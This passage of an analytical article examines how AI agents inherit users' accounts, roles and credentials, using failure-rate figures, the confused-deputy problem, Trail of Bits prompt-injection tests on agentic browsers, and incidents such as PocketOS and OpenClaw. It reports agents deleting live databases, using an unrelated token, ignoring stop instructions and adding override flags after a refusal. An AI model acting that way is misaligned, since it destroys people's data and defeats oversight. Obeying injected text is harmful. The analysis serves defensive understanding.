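| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy greatly reduced the failure rates of the three older models, cutting Sol's by about four-fifths. Astra, the newest, did much better than the others without the policy but only slightly better than Terra with it. The right-hand column is more relevant to users because OpenAI gives them the policy by default. Failure rates there are still about 4 to 7 per cent. Some of these failures may be clicks that the model didn't identify as transactions, but OpenAI doesn't break the failures down by cause.

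These tests are deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary shopping. They do suggest that an agent like Sol, which scored 98 per cent for asking before a transaction, can still make a good many unauthorised ones when the situation is confusing.

OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra reports a larger improvement, saying that on an internal benchmark the model produced unintended outcomes 89 per cent less often than Sol and 74.7 per cent less often than Claude Fable 5.1, a model from its competitor Anthropic. In the system card, the overall rate of such outcomes falls from 8.0 per cent for Sol to 3.0 per cent for Astra when both have the confirmation policy, a reduction of about 63 per cent. The two comparisons may use different sets of tasks. Both come from OpenAI, which sells Astra, and the comparison with Anthropic's model would be more convincing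 if someone else had run it.

OpenAI's promises have also changed. *Introducing Operator* said that the agent should ask before it submits an order. According to OpenAI, by 2026 it had a general policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that developers can adapt when they build their own products on GPT-5.6. A customer using another developer's shopping app therefore can't assume that it asks for confirmation as often as ChatGPT does.

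### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

Kiplinger compares an agent that makes an unwanted purchase to someone you have lent your card to. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still considers the payment authorised because you handed over the card. The comparison supports what Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, said in an interview, which is that banks treat an agent's purchases as the customer's responsibility. Painter has an interest in the subject, since he proposes that agents verify the customer's identity again.

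On this view, Fowler would have had a weak claim against his bank because he had signed Operator in to an account where his card was saved, even though he never told it to buy anything. His written request would have been his best evidence. ConsumerAffairs advises customers to keep their instructions to the agent, along with any spending limits and approvals, for use in a dispute. The agent's record would have been less helpful, since it had the wrong total.

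In the fake Walmart case, the bank might call the first payment authorised, because the customer asked for a watch and the agent entered the card number. Any later charges the thieves made with that number would clearly be fraud. If the customer lost loyalty points instead, there may be no bank to ask, and the customer would have to persuade the retailer to restore them.

An agent can also commit its user to more than a card payment. Sebastian Heyneman, who founded a technology company in San Francisco, told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. CBS News, citing The New York Times, reports that the agent got him one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. Andrew Lee, whose company Tasklet makes the agent, said that such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict, and that his company doesn't yet recommend using agents for shopping.

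American Express covers errors made by some agents, and Kiplinger calls it the only card provider that currently protects customers against an agent's incorrect purchases. Customers would need to check that both they and their agent qualify. An agent that types the card number into a shop's website may not qualify.

The payment method an agent uses affects the customer's rights even when no special cover exists. ConsumerAffairs, citing Reuters, reports that banks including NatWest and Bank of America have warned that agents may steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection. The FTC recommends credit cards for online shopping because they offer protections when a purchase goes wrong. Kiplinger, however, relays Painter's suggestion that the agent use a separate checking account with a small balance. This limits how much the customer can lose, but may make it harder to recover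 money the agent spends.

The customer often chooses which card the agent will charge long before the agent starts work, by leaving that card as the shop's default. For example, someone with an American Express card may still have an old debit card as the default at a grocery service. If an agent using that account orders $31 of eggs by mistake, the charge goes to the debit card, and the American Express cover doesn't apply.

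## Which account is signed in and what its role permits

A saved card lets an agent spend its user's money, and an account's role can let the agent change or destroy things that other people depend on. When the agent clicks, the server uses the session cookie to identify the account and the account's role to determine whether the action is allowed.

### One "Delete project" button, four accounts

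Google Cloud, which rents out computing to companies, documents its roles in detail. A company keeps its servers, databases and files there in projects, which it can group into folders under a single organisation. Deleting a project requires a specific permission. Google Cloud's *Access control for projects with IAM* explains that administrators grant permissions in bundles called roles.

Suppose a hotel chain has 30 projects, one of which runs its booking site. An agent assigned to clear out unused projects mistakes the booking project for an old trial and presses "Delete project" (Google's term is "shut down").

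| Role of the signed-in account | Result of the click | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer | Refusal | Nobody |
| Editor | Refusal | Nobody, but the account can still change most things inside the project |
| Owner | The booking site stops working | Guests and hotel staff |
| Organisation administrator | Refusal at first, but the account can give itself the missing role | Potentially the users of all 30 projects |

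In the last row, the most senior account gets a refusal. The Organization Admin role lets its holder control who may do what across the whole company, but Google Cloud's *2.1 IAM*, a training text, explains that it doesn't include permission for other actions, such as creating folders. The refusal is easy to get around because, as Google Cloud warns, anyone who can set access policies can grant all other permissions. In *GCP project deletion problem*, on Google's developer forum, someone advises a user who can't delete a project to check for the Organization Admin or Owner role and then add a role called Project Deleter. An agent that treats a refusal as a technical fault could follow the same advice, much as the shopping agent with the declined cards kept trying other ways to pay.

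How many people a mistake affects also depends on where the role was granted. A role granted on one project covers that project, but a role granted on a folder or the organisation also covers everything beneath it. Two accounts can both have the Owner role when one controls the booking site and the other controls all 30 projects. Google Cloud automatically makes whoever creates a project its owner, so an agent that sets up a project in its user's account gives that account full control over it.

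Deleting a project takes effect at once, according to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, but owners have 30 days to restore it before Google permanently removes the project and its data. Restoring the project doesn't reconnect its billing account. Google emails the user who started the deletion and anyone listed as a technical contact. If an agent deleted the project through someone's account, that person gets the email and may not know why.

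Project Deleter is not necessarily a safer role than Owner, even though it contains only one permission. That permission covers deletion, and restoring a project takes a different one. An agent with this role alone could delete the booking site but not restore it.

A click from an owner's account can also fail. Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens* describes a lien, which blocks a project's deletion until somebody removes the lien. Google Cloud places some liens automatically, for instance on a project whose service accounts (logins that software uses) may be attached to resources in other projects. A developer who tested the agent on a project with a lien would see the deletion refused and might wrongly think the account's role had prevented it.

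Some products hide buttons that the signed-in account's role doesn't permit it to use. In *Cannot delete projects on*, a forum thread about an old version of the code-hosting software GitLab, a user and several colleagues couldn't find the delete option. It appeared when the user tried the company's owner account. The missing option would have been good evidence to an agent that its account lacked permission. A typed command doesn't show what the account is permitted to do. *gcloud projects delete*, Google Cloud's manual page for deleting projects from a command line, shows a command that names the project but not the user. The command runs as the "active account", so the same text can delete a project under one account and return an error under another. An optional setting lets the agent name the account in the command, which makes the choice explicit.

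### Accounts that are easy to confuse

Many services let a person sign in to several accounts at once and switch between them from a menu. A freelance bookkeeper might have two clients' accounts open at the same accounting service. If an agent follows a link to the service and lands in the wrong client's account, clicking "Delete invoice" deletes that client's invoice. The only visible sign of which account is active may be a small circle with the client's initial, which doesn't help much if both clients' names start with the same letter.

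The browser profile can also determine which account an agent uses. A person can keep a work profile and a personal one in the same browser, each with its own cookies and saved cards, so the same web address can open a different account in each. An agent asked to cancel "my" design-software subscription while running in the work profile could cancel the one that the whole department uses.

Access delegated by a colleague is harder to spot, because the name on the screen is correct. Suppose a man going on leave makes his colleague an owner of the booking project and forgets to reverse the change when he returns. Her account looks the same as it did before, but if her agent clicks "Delete project", it will now take down the site instead of getting an error message.

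Some companies instead run one agent for all their staff and give it its own login. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, points out that an employee may then get more access through the agent than they have themselves. Someone who can't open a confidential code repository could ask the agent to fetch the contents, and the request would succeed because the server checks the agent's login rather than the employee's role.

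### Sensitive actions that stay unlocked

A role usually lasts for months, but some permissions begin and expire within a day. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, requires signed-in users to authenticate again before certain actions. These include deleting the account, creating access tokens (which work like passwords for software), authorising outside applications and changing people's roles in a team. For a time afterwards, the account is in "sudo mode" and the user can take these actions without authenticating again. When GitHub (2013) introduced the feature, it said it wanted to protect dangerous actions without making people enter their passwords constantly.

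GitHub's *Sudo mode* gives the current period as two hours. Every sensitive action restarts the clock, so the window is open at time t whenever

t − t_last < 2 hours

where t_last is the time of the latest authentication or sensitive action. If an administrator enters a password at 9:00 to add a webhook (an automatic message to another system) and her agent edits it at 10:45, the window stays open until 12:45. An agent that does this sort of work every hour or so could keep it open all day on one password. The app stores' purchase windows, which let children run up charges, lasted 15 minutes to an hour.

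Other products have different rules, so an agent that works in several of them can't apply what it learned in one to the others. Crowdin, a translation platform, allows five minutes in its enterprise version. Geocodio's *Sudo mode* lasts 60 minutes, but users can end it early from a menu. The design for *Sudo mode* in Redmine, a project-management program, sets a minimum of 15 minutes and restarts the timer as GitHub does. Its stated purpose is to limit damage from a hijacked session, including one left open on a computer. An agent using an open session is in much the same position as a person who sits down at that computer, except that the agent has the owner's permission.

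Some companies manage their employees' GitHub accounts through their own sign-in system. GitHub holds no password for these accounts, so only the user who first set up the company's enterprise gets sudo prompts. An operator who has seen the prompt on a personal account might wrongly assume that it also protects the work account. GitHub is previewing an option that sends users back to the employer's sign-in system before a protected action, but the company has to turn it on.

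### The confused deputy

A program that acts for someone else can cause damage when it holds more permission than that person does. The standard account of this problem is *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). In it, Norm Hardy, who had worked at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, tells a story from about eleven years earlier that he calls nearly true.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something the computer can run. Users could name a file where it would write debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission,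 and the notes overwrote the billing records.

Hardy couldn't find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the notes was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Checking for the billing file by name wouldn't have protected the other sensitive files, and blocking the whole directory would have stopped users with a legitimate reason to write there.

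The underlying problem, he argued, was that the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and Tymshare. It needed the user's authority for the notes and Tymshare's for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which one the operating system should apply. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files.

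Hardy preferred to fix this with capabilities. A capability is a single object that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. Someone with no right to change the billing file couldn't give the compiler a capability for it, so the compiler wouldn't need to detect the trick. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different. That fits Hardy's experience that adding rules to the old system didn't solve the problem.

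An agent in its user's browser is in a similar position to the compiler. Suppose the user asks it to summarise some hotel reviews, which needs no special permission, while the browser is signed in to the user's email and the company's Google Cloud account. If the agent goes to either site, the browser attaches the login cookie, and the agent has no standard way to limit the request to the authority it needs for the reviews. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, apply Hardy's argument to coding agents. The agent's two masters are the person who installed it and whatever outside document or tool description it read last.

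Unlike Hardy's compiler, which couldn't find a file name suspicious, an agent can recognise a strange request and refuse it. This is an advantage, but it depends on the agent's judgement each time. With a capability, the operating system would have blocked the request however badly the compiler understood the situation.

An agent can misuse an account's privileges even when nobody intends harm. A woman with temporary control of her colleague's project has both the authority of her normal role and the authority he lent her. If she asks her agent to delete "my unused projects", it may delete his too.

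### Why a stranger's text is more dangerous in a signed-in browser

A language model receives its user's instructions and the text of a web page as one body of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts are orders. In a prompt injection attack, someone who controls text on a page writes instructions there in the hope that the agent will follow them. If the agent does, it carries out that person's request with the permissions of the user's session, much as the compiler in Hardy's story applied its own permissions to a file name the user had supplied.

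*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, shows how much more an attacker can do when an agent has access to the user's logged-in sessions. The company's researchers tested several browsers with built-in agents. Using only injected text, they could make an agent give false answers, including that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They could extract the user's conversation with the agent if it could also send requests to outside addresses. If it could use the user's logins as well, they could get private information from sites unrelated to the hostile page.

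A browser's same-origin policy normally stops code on one site from reading a user's data on another. An agent gets around it by reading both sites into the same conversation. Trail of Bits found that agentic browsers automatically reuse the user's cookies for requests the agent makes, and compares the result to the older cross-site attack that concerned Barth.

Visiting only well-known sites doesn't remove the risk. In one test, the hostile text arrived in an Instagram direct message, which the agent read when the user asked it to summarize recent messages. The site was genuine and the user was correctly signed in, but a stranger had written part of the page.

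In another test, the user asked for a summary of a page, and the agent silently signed them in to an account that the attacker controlled. Anything the user then typed or uploaded, believing the account was their own, could go to the attacker. In the notation c = f(a, s), the attacker changed s, and the user then performed a.

For now, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser that can't use the person's cookies, though it accepts that this gives up much of the convenience that attracts people to these products. For the longer term, it proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. An agent that had read nothing from outside could send requests anywhere, one that had read a single site could contact only that site, and one that had read several could contact none.

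Applied strictly, this rule would prevent a lot of ordinary work. An agent comparing kettles couldn't open a second shop's website after reading the first. The rule also wouldn't stop the Instagram attack from sending stolen information through Instagram's own chat, because the agent would still have permission to contact Instagram. Trail of Bits says the idea needs more research.

The analysis doesn't name the browsers, because their makers declined to coordinate with Trail of Bits on disclosure, and it gives no success rates. But the design it criticises is common. *Open Sesame!*, an overview from May 2026, reports that Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's Codex extension for Chrome all work inside the user's signed-in sessions.

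### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

Goel tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, partly to see whether it would use more power than a task required. Some tasks only required reading and writing files, but the agent could also run any command on the computer. It ran commands for these tasks in 4 out of 10 runs, even though nobody was attacking it. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, and newer models may behave differently.

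An incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, raised the same issue at a larger scale. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Amazon's AI coding agent Kiro had caused an outage the previous December. Amazon disputed this in a published reply. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report.

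| | Financial Times, as reported by The Decoder | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The outage | A system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours | A brief, "extremely limited" event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one region |
| The cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI |
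| Permissions | AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them | The engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Approval | The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would | Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default |
| A second incident | Another outage involved a different tool, Amazon Q Developer | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

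Both sides agree that an outage hit a cost-management feature in December and that AI tools were involved. An AWS spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters, and Amazon called the tools' involvement "a coincidence". Neither side has published the engineer's instructions or Kiro's record of what it did, so it is unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion or had changed the default so that Kiro didn't need to ask.

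Both explanations can be true. Kiro may have chosen a drastic action, as the newspaper reported, and the engineer's role may have allowed it to take effect, as Amazon said. With a narrower role, the same decision might have produced only an error message. Amazon is correct that an engineer with that role could have done the same damage by hand, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but didn't give figures.

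Amazon's phrase "broader permissions than expected", which a spokesperson also gave to The Stack, suggests that the people responsible didn't know what the role allowed. If so, asking the engineer beforehand to confirm the account's permissions might not have helped. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to its live production systems. The Stack noted that the company didn't say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

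A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site and app. According to Fortune (2026), the company said only one outage involved AI, and that its systems had allowed a user error to have a "broader impact than it should have". Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor.

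## Production and test environments that look alike

An account's role determines whether a command may run, but often not whether it will change production or the test environment, which many companies call staging. Developers make the two similar on purpose, so that tests are a good guide to how the live system will behave. The similarity also makes it easy for an agent to act on the wrong one.

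### What decides which copy a command reaches

Many commands don't name the environment they will change. The software determines the environment from another source, such as a file the agent never opened or a setting someone chose last week.

| What selects the environment | Where it is | How an action meant for the test copy reaches live data |
|---|---|---|
| Host name | In the web address | The address lacks the word "staging" |
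| Connection string | In a configuration file | Someone pasted in the live database's address |
| Cloud or cluster profile | In a setting on the developer's computer | Someone selected the live profile and didn't switch back |
| API key | In a configuration file or password store | The key is the live one |
| State file | In the project's folder or shared storage | The file lists live servers |
| Linked folder | In the file system | A folder inside the test copy leads to the live files |

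Stripe, which processes card payments for other businesses, gives each business a test key that starts with "sk_test_" and a live key that starts with "sk_live_". A program sends the same request to the same address with either key, but Stripe simulates the payment for a test key and charges a real card for a live one. Programs normally read the key from a configuration file under a name such as STRIPE_KEY, so an agent working on the program may see only that name and not the prefix that shows which key it is.

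A selected profile is harder to notice because it may not appear in the project. Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of computers called clusters, saves the developer's last cluster selection and sends later commands there. If the developer switched to the live cluster on Friday to investigate a fault, an agent that deletes a service on Monday will delete it from the live cluster unless its command specifies another cluster.

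The same database command can have different outcomes depending on which database it reaches. Prisma, a tool programmers use to manage a database's structure, finds the database through a connection string. This line of text contains the database's address and usually a user name and password, and developers often keep it in a file called `.env`. Before version 8, Prisma had a command, `prisma migrate reset --force`, that wiped the database at that address and rebuilt its tables.

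| Database named in `.env` | What the command does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A practice copy on the developer's laptop | Wipes the data and rebuilds the tables | A few minutes to reload the sample data |
| A shop's live database | Wipes the data and rebuilds the tables | Every order since the last backup |

The command is identical in the production and test environments. In the notation c = f(a, s), s differs only by one line of a file.

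Since August 2025 Prisma has tried to recognise when a coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor is running it, and has asked for explicit confirmation before a reset of this kind. The check depends on the command and the program running it (Prisma, 2025). The announcement mentions no check on which database the command would reach, so the guard presumably interrupts an agent resetting a practice copy just as it would one about to erase a shop's live database. A risk label on a button has the same weakness. The guard also depends on Prisma's developers having thought of every command that can do damage.

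### Live data that an agent treated as disposable

In July 2026 an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's personal website. It used a Prisma command that normally compares two versions of a database's structure. The database was hosted on Supabase. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July. The fullest account is Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), a report for a Russian security news site based on the developer's Reddit post.

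The developer was reworking some comparison pages on the site. Claude had direct access to the live database and permission to run commands and repair problems on its own. The loss happened in four steps:

1. Claude ran `prisma migrate diff`. To work out what structure the project should have, Prisma replays the project's past migrations, which are files of commands that change the structure. It does this in a spare database called a shadow database.
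2. Claude had to tell Prisma where the shadow database was, and gave it the address of the live one.
3. Prisma wipes a shadow database at the start of every run without asking, and it did so here.
4. Prisma then began to rebuild the tables from an out-of-date folder of migrations.

The wipe affected all 22 tables. The site lost nearly 130 software tool entries, 21 comparisons, and its users, reviews and likes. Two tables, for blog posts and API keys, disappeared entirely because the old migrations didn't include them. The other 20 presumably kept their names, so the list of tables alone would have looked nearly complete.

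The developer recovered part of the missing data from backups and other sources, and had to rebuild and refill the site. According to the AI Incident Database, the developer eventually recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

Antipov writes that Claude mistook the live database for a temporary one. The command is consistent with that explanation, but Claude may instead have known that the database was live and not known that Prisma wipes whatever database it receives in that position. Checking the address would have helped with the first mistake but not the second. Claude told the developer that the database was destroyed and took the blame, but this doesn't show which mistake it made.

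People can make this mistake too, and Prisma's documentation warns them not to use the same address for both databases. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Will Madden (2026), writing for Prisma, argues that losses like this one are failures of the tool more than of the agent. Madden points out that Prisma usually creates and deletes the shadow database itself. Hosting services often don't allow that, so their customers have to enter an address by hand, and one address in the wrong field is enough to erase real data.

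Madden is also promoting Prisma 8, which plans migrations without a shadow database and has no reset command. Each database carries a marker recording the version of its structure, and a migration runs only if that version is the one it starts from. Madden says this stops a migration when the connection string is wrong, and it should if the wrong database is at a different version. But a company that keeps its staging copy up to date will often have both databases at the same version, and then the marker won't prevent the mistake.

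In an older case from the same article, an agent asked to change one field in a database deleted 87 tables because the `.env` file pointed to production. Madden blames the error messages that database tools print when they block a risky command, because they include the option that overrides the block, such as `--accept-data-loss`. A person may stop after reading such a message, but an agent trying to make the command succeed can simply add the option and run it again.

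The wrong state file can do the same damage as the wrong connection string. Terraform, a tool that sets up servers from written instructions, keeps a state file listing what it manages, and its "destroy" command removes everything in that file. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move one website onto the same infrastructure as another, against Claude's advice. The state file listed the live site, so "destroy" removed it, along with its database and backup snapshots. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that Grigorev lost two and a half years of records but later recovered them.

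#### The 614 junctions

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical data on stock options. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer told Claude to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding the "mirror", the developer's test copy of the project.

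The old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that looks like any other but leads to a folder elsewhere on the computer. These junctions led back to the live project, so a file could have the mirror's name in its path and still be live.

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes how Claude wrote a script to clear out the old mirror because the project's script couldn't refresh it in place. Claude's script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 live ones.

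Claude included a safeguard for links when it wrote the script, but the safeguard failed, and the accounts differ on why. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the script was meant to avoid following symbolic links, which Windows treats separately from junctions. According to TechRadar, the script protected the junctions themselves but not the folders beneath them.

The project used Git, which records past versions of files so that programmers can restore them. Git kept those records inside the live project, so the script deleted them too. A list of 7,221 file names survived without the files' contents. GitHub could have kept a second copy elsewhere, but the developer admitted to not using it properly. This account comes from a single Reddit post that its author has since deleted, and nobody appears to have checked the logs independently.

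Claude Opus 5 was also involved in a smaller accident of this type. It mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

### PocketOS: a test task and a token that reached production

An agent working in a test environment can still damage the live one if it finds a credential that reaches both. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is a first-hand account by the company's founder, Crane.

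The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage where the hosting company Railway keeps a customer's data. It found the API token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes, including those in production. The agent sent Railway one request, and Railway deleted the live database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

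Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the most recent other backup PocketOS could find was three months old. The next morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Published reports disagree about the date of the deletion. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", but 25 April was a Saturday. Crane says it happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement on 23 April, which makes it 24 April. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* both give that date.

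When Crane wrote, about 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, but it later did. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway reported that the customer was "back up with all their data", and his article *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* adds that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not the customer has set up any. *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, by a Railway customer who posts as docrocket-mad, dates Railway's article to 29 April, five days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. Articles from the first weekend don't mention the recovery because they predate it. PocketOS and its customers lost several days of normal business and a great deal of effort, but apparently no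 data permanently.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project, and says PocketOS's token had the broadest access available. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave it too much access. So both accounts support Crane's main point, that he could easily store the token without knowing what it could do.

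It also mattered that the agent used Railway's API. Customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in the dashboard, but deletions through the API were immediate. A Railway employee had explained this difference to another customer, whose volume disappeared on 13 April, in a help-forum thread called *Postgress volume lost*. A developer who had once undone a deletion in the dashboard could reasonably have expected to undo this one. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay.

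#### What the agent's confession is evidence of

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had broken the rules in its instructions. Crane presents this as a confession "on the record".

The agent's answer is weak evidence of the cause. A language model can reread what it wrote earlier in a conversation, but it has no separate record of why it wrote it. If it were asked to explain a disaster and its instructions already listed safety rules, it would probably write something like this whatever had led to the command. The stated reason may be true, but the agent may equally have given no thought to environments and come up with the idea of a wrong guess only when Crane asked.

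The request, the token and the result are better evidence, and Crane and Railway agree on all three. Someone could investigate the cause further by running the same situation many times and changing one fact in each set of runs, such as whether the volume's name contained the word "production". If the agent deleted the volume equally often either way, a mistaken guess about staging would be an unlikely explanation. Nobody appears to have published such a test for PocketOS.

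### The OpenClaw mailbox

Testing an agent on an account where mistakes don't matter is good practice, but it can miss problems that appear only in the real one. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used the open-source agent OpenClaw to sort email. She first tried it on what she called a toy inbox, and The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it worked well there for weeks.

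In February 2026 she moved the agent to her real inbox. According to the post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting mail. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she sent it four messages, first asking what it was doing and then telling it to stop. It carried on, so she ran to the computer it was working on to stop it. TechRadar reports that it deleted or archived hundreds of emails.

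Yue's explanation is that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation approaches the limit, the agent software replaces the earlier part with a summary. She believes the summary left out her instruction to wait.

A toy inbox would not reveal this because it is too small to trigger compaction. Suppose the model has room for 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an average email takes up 500. Compaction would then begin before the agent had read 400 emails, so a toy inbox of 50 would not trigger it, however many times Yue ran the test. These figures are invented because she didn't give the size of either inbox.

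Suppose the agent had also handled the toy inbox 100 times without a mistake. That would be decent evidence that it fails less than about 3 per cent of the time on small inboxes, but almost no evidence about large ones, because compaction didn't happen in any of the 100 trials. The number of emails in an account is also part of the account state, though it's easy to overlook because it isn't a permission or a setting.

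Yue's explanation is plausible and partly fits the screenshot she posted. Willison describes one of the agent's commands as trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its "keep list". The agent had apparently retained the sorting task but lost the condition attached to it. But compaction doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop. Her messages may have waited in a queue until it finished what it was doing, or it may have read them and ignored them.

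The developer in the Supabase case had also relied on past experience. In the post excerpted by the AI Incident Database, the developer says that older models had worked on the same project and "never wiped my database". Those models may have been more careful, or may never have needed a shadow database.

### Two dropped tables and no loss

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a case in which agents deleted tables in a live database without any malfunction. Three developers on one team had turned off the setting that made their coding agents ask before each command, because the questions interrupted their work. Their computers also held credentials for the production databases.

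During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran DROP TABLE, the command that deletes a database table, on production systems. Each deleted a temporary table that the developer had just created and planned to rebuild. A review of the logs found that the developers had authorised the work and that the company had lost no production data. Under the company's rules, the deletions were therefore not security incidents.

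Salomon and colleagues use the case to separate an agent's mandate from its effective authority. The mandate is what its task and the company's policies authorise it to do. Effective authority is everything it can cause in practice, once its tools, credentials and network access are combined with whatever controls reliably stop it. If M is the set of effects within the mandate and E the set of effects the agent can cause, the gap between them is

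G = E \ M

that is, everything in E that isn't in M. Both deletions were in M. But G could have contained the deletion of any other table that the same credentials reached, because nothing in the setup distinguished a temporary table from one full of customer records before the command ran. What protected the customer records was that the task didn't lead either agent to delete them.

At PocketOS, an agent working on a routine staging task deleted a production volume. Its token allowed the deletion, but the task did not authorise it. An operator can estimate in advance which unauthorised actions an agent could take by listing what each credential can do. Predicting which one it will take is much harder, since the same access might lead to a deleted table in one session and a leaked password in the next.

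The boundaries of M are often unclear. Salomon and colleagues say that the available evidence may support an action, contradict it or leave its status unknown, and that unknown cases should be reviewed but not counted as violations. Even their sample record for the two dropped tables has space to note whether anyone had explicitly asked for deletions in production.

They propose that companies treat this kind of exposure as a vulnerability, with an owner and a record that stays open until somebody fixes it or formally accepts the risk. They call it an agentic posture vulnerability and set four conditions:

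- The setup that creates it lasts beyond a single event.
- It applies to tasks that people normally expect to give the agent.
- The agent can cause a serious effect.
- That effect goes beyond the mandate, lacks a check that it ought to have, or leaves too little evidence to trace afterwards.

By this standard, the three developers' setup was a vulnerability even on the day nothing went wrong. That seems right, because the exposure would have been the same if one of the tables had mattered. But exposure doesn't measure how likely harm is. Many engineers hold passwords to live systems for years without deleting anything important, and closing every such gap would slow down a lot of legitimate work. Salomon and colleagues work for Bluebear Security and haven't released the underlying logs. They say the case doesn't show how common such setups are.

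### Why these cases give no failure rate

To calculate a failure rate, we need to know how many times agents caused harm and how many times they worked in conditions where they could have. Incident collections include only some of the harmful cases and don't record the total. The AI Incident Database, which gathers published reports, bases its entry on the Supabase case on the developer's Reddit post and two websites. It cannot count the sessions in which an agent had access to a live database and did its job.

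Suppose there were 20 known cases of agents deleting live data in a year. That would be one known loss per 1,000 sessions if agents worked with access to live data 20,000 times that year, or one per million if they did so 20 million times. The rate can't be calculated from the number of cases alone.

The reports aren't a representative sample of the losses. The post about the deleted junctions drew more than 1,400 responses in five days, partly because the agent had told the developer, by name, that it had broken something. A company that restores a table from last night's backup has little reason to tell anyone. The incident with the two dropped tables became public only because a security firm wanted an example.

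A company could estimate a rate by recording every destructive command its agents sent to production over several months, including the harmless ones, and counting how many went beyond the mandate. The estimate would apply to that company's agents, credentials and tasks. It would still need careful interpretation, because a single serious loss in a few thousand commands is consistent with a wide range of rates.

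For the same reason, the cases can't show which company's models are safest. Anthropic's models were running in the Supabase, junction, PocketOS and Terraform cases. They may be more likely than others to delete live data, or they may do more of this kind of work. There is no way to tell without knowing how many uneventful sessions each company's models had.

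## How much the visible page leaves out

When an agent orders unwanted eggs or deletes a live database, incident reports rarely show whether the agent missed a clue on the screen or there was none. An experiment can separate these possibilities by keeping the screen the same and changing only the underlying state. *The GUI Is Not the State* does this for Android apps, and also derives a minimum error for any prediction that relies on the screen alone.

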